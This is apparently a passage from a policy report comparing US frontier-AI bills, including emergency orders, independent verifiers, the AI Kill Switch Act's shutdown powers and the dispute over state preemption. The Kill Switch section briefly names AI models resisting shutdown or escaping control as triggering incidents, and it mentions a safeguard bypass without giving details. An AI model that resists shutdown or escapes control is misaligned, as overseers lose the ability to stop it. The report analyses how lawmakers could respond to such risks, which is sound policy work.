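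There are also few experts to staff these bodies, and they move between employers. Since working on the Ziosi study, one author has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, while Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show bias, but the condition that verifiers be "independent of the AI industry" will be hard to meet in a field this small. Developers would have no duty to hire a verifier until a year after the first one with room for clients received its licence, so if no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

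### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict an individual model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction could cover development and internal use as well as release. Developers would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time.

The process would begin with a provisional order, which would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to decide. At the hearing, the government would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

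A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings and publish it, with redactions if necessary. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The developer could ask for the order to be removed and would get an answer within 14 days.

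These safeguards are much stronger than the ones Anthropic had in June, when the government did not at first publish its reasons. But the government would carry the burden of proof only at the hearing, which the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would run. In court, the developer would have to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. A restriction like June's, which lasted 18 days, could still end without a ruling on whether the evidence justified it.

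Another clause would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. That would make it much harder to repeat the June letter on safety grounds. But officials could continue to use export law by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign intelligence services. The clause would also be less effective against an informal request like the one to OpenAI, because the company might comply without suing.

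### What happens before a dangerous release?

The most serious objection to general rules is that they do not stop a dangerous release in advance. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by allowing emergency orders to block models still in development. Verifiers would also have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers.

For everyone else, the Secretary might learn of the danger too late, because a developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release. That may be tolerable for a model that stays on the developer's computers, but not for one whose weights anybody can download. An emergency order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not other people who had already copied the model. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to submit the report some weeks before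 they publish any weights.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have decided for themselves whether to release a model, without needing a permit, but they would have broken the law by releasing one they should have known was dangerous. The amended law dropped this rule, so a developer can meet its disclosure duties and still make a reckless decision to release a model.

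### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a shorter bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would mainly require covered companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the company offers them as a service and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill measures computing cost at current cloud prices, so a model would need more computation to qualify as prices fell. The Department of Homeland Security could correct for this when it updates the definitions each year.

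After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take action proportionate to the danger. Within 48 hours, the company could ask the department to reconsider. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Companies would therefore reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but these orders have no expiry date. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

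The bill may not cover the two events that its sponsors, in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), say it addresses: the Hugging Face breach and the shutdown of Anthropic's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the breach began in a test that included an unreleased model. In Anthropic's case, researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards. The bill applies only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping control or causing at least 10 deaths, so a newly discovered weakness probably doesn't qualify.

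### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, wanted to add rules on containing models. In late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills expire. He could reintroduce it in the next session from a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and he will hold their fourth-highest post there.

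The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns state laws. As introduced, the Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statutes this ban targets. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revised plan that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text had followed, and that Lieu would reject any bill that stopped states from going further.

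A single national rule would spare developers from complying with several different regimes. But if Congress overrode the state laws and set weak standards, California could no longer make up for them with stricter ones. A federal minimum would avoid that problem and keep states from competing for developers by relaxing their rules, as they once did for corporations. Companies would still have more than one set of duties, but the state laws are similar enough that this should not be a heavy burden.

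Some senators want to go further than general rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let officials block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The law could work like an emergency brake or like case-by-case approval, depending on how often officials used the blocking power.

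### The case for no licensing at all

Opponents of licensing, such as Adam Thierer, think new technology should be legal by default and that ordinary law should deal with any harm it does. The laws in this section already leave frontier AI development legal by default, since none requires a permit. The remaining disagreement is about whether frontier developers should have any special duties.

The best argument against general rules is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. Once a statute requires frameworks, audits and verifiers, companies will spend money on satisfying auditors even if a cheaper test would catch more dangers. Large developers can afford this more easily than small ones and will have more influence over the details. Developers also already face lawsuits and fraud laws, and customers can leave a company whose products are unsafe. The Carnegie study raises the same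 concern about premature rules, although it supports SB 53.

However, lawsuits are least useful for the disasters these laws cover. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Victims may also struggle to prove what a model did if the developer has kept no public record of its tests. Incident reports and published frameworks cost little compared with training a frontier model, and they would help courts as well as regulators. The case for compulsory verifiers is weaker because their tests are still immature and nobody has shown that enough independent verifiers can exist.
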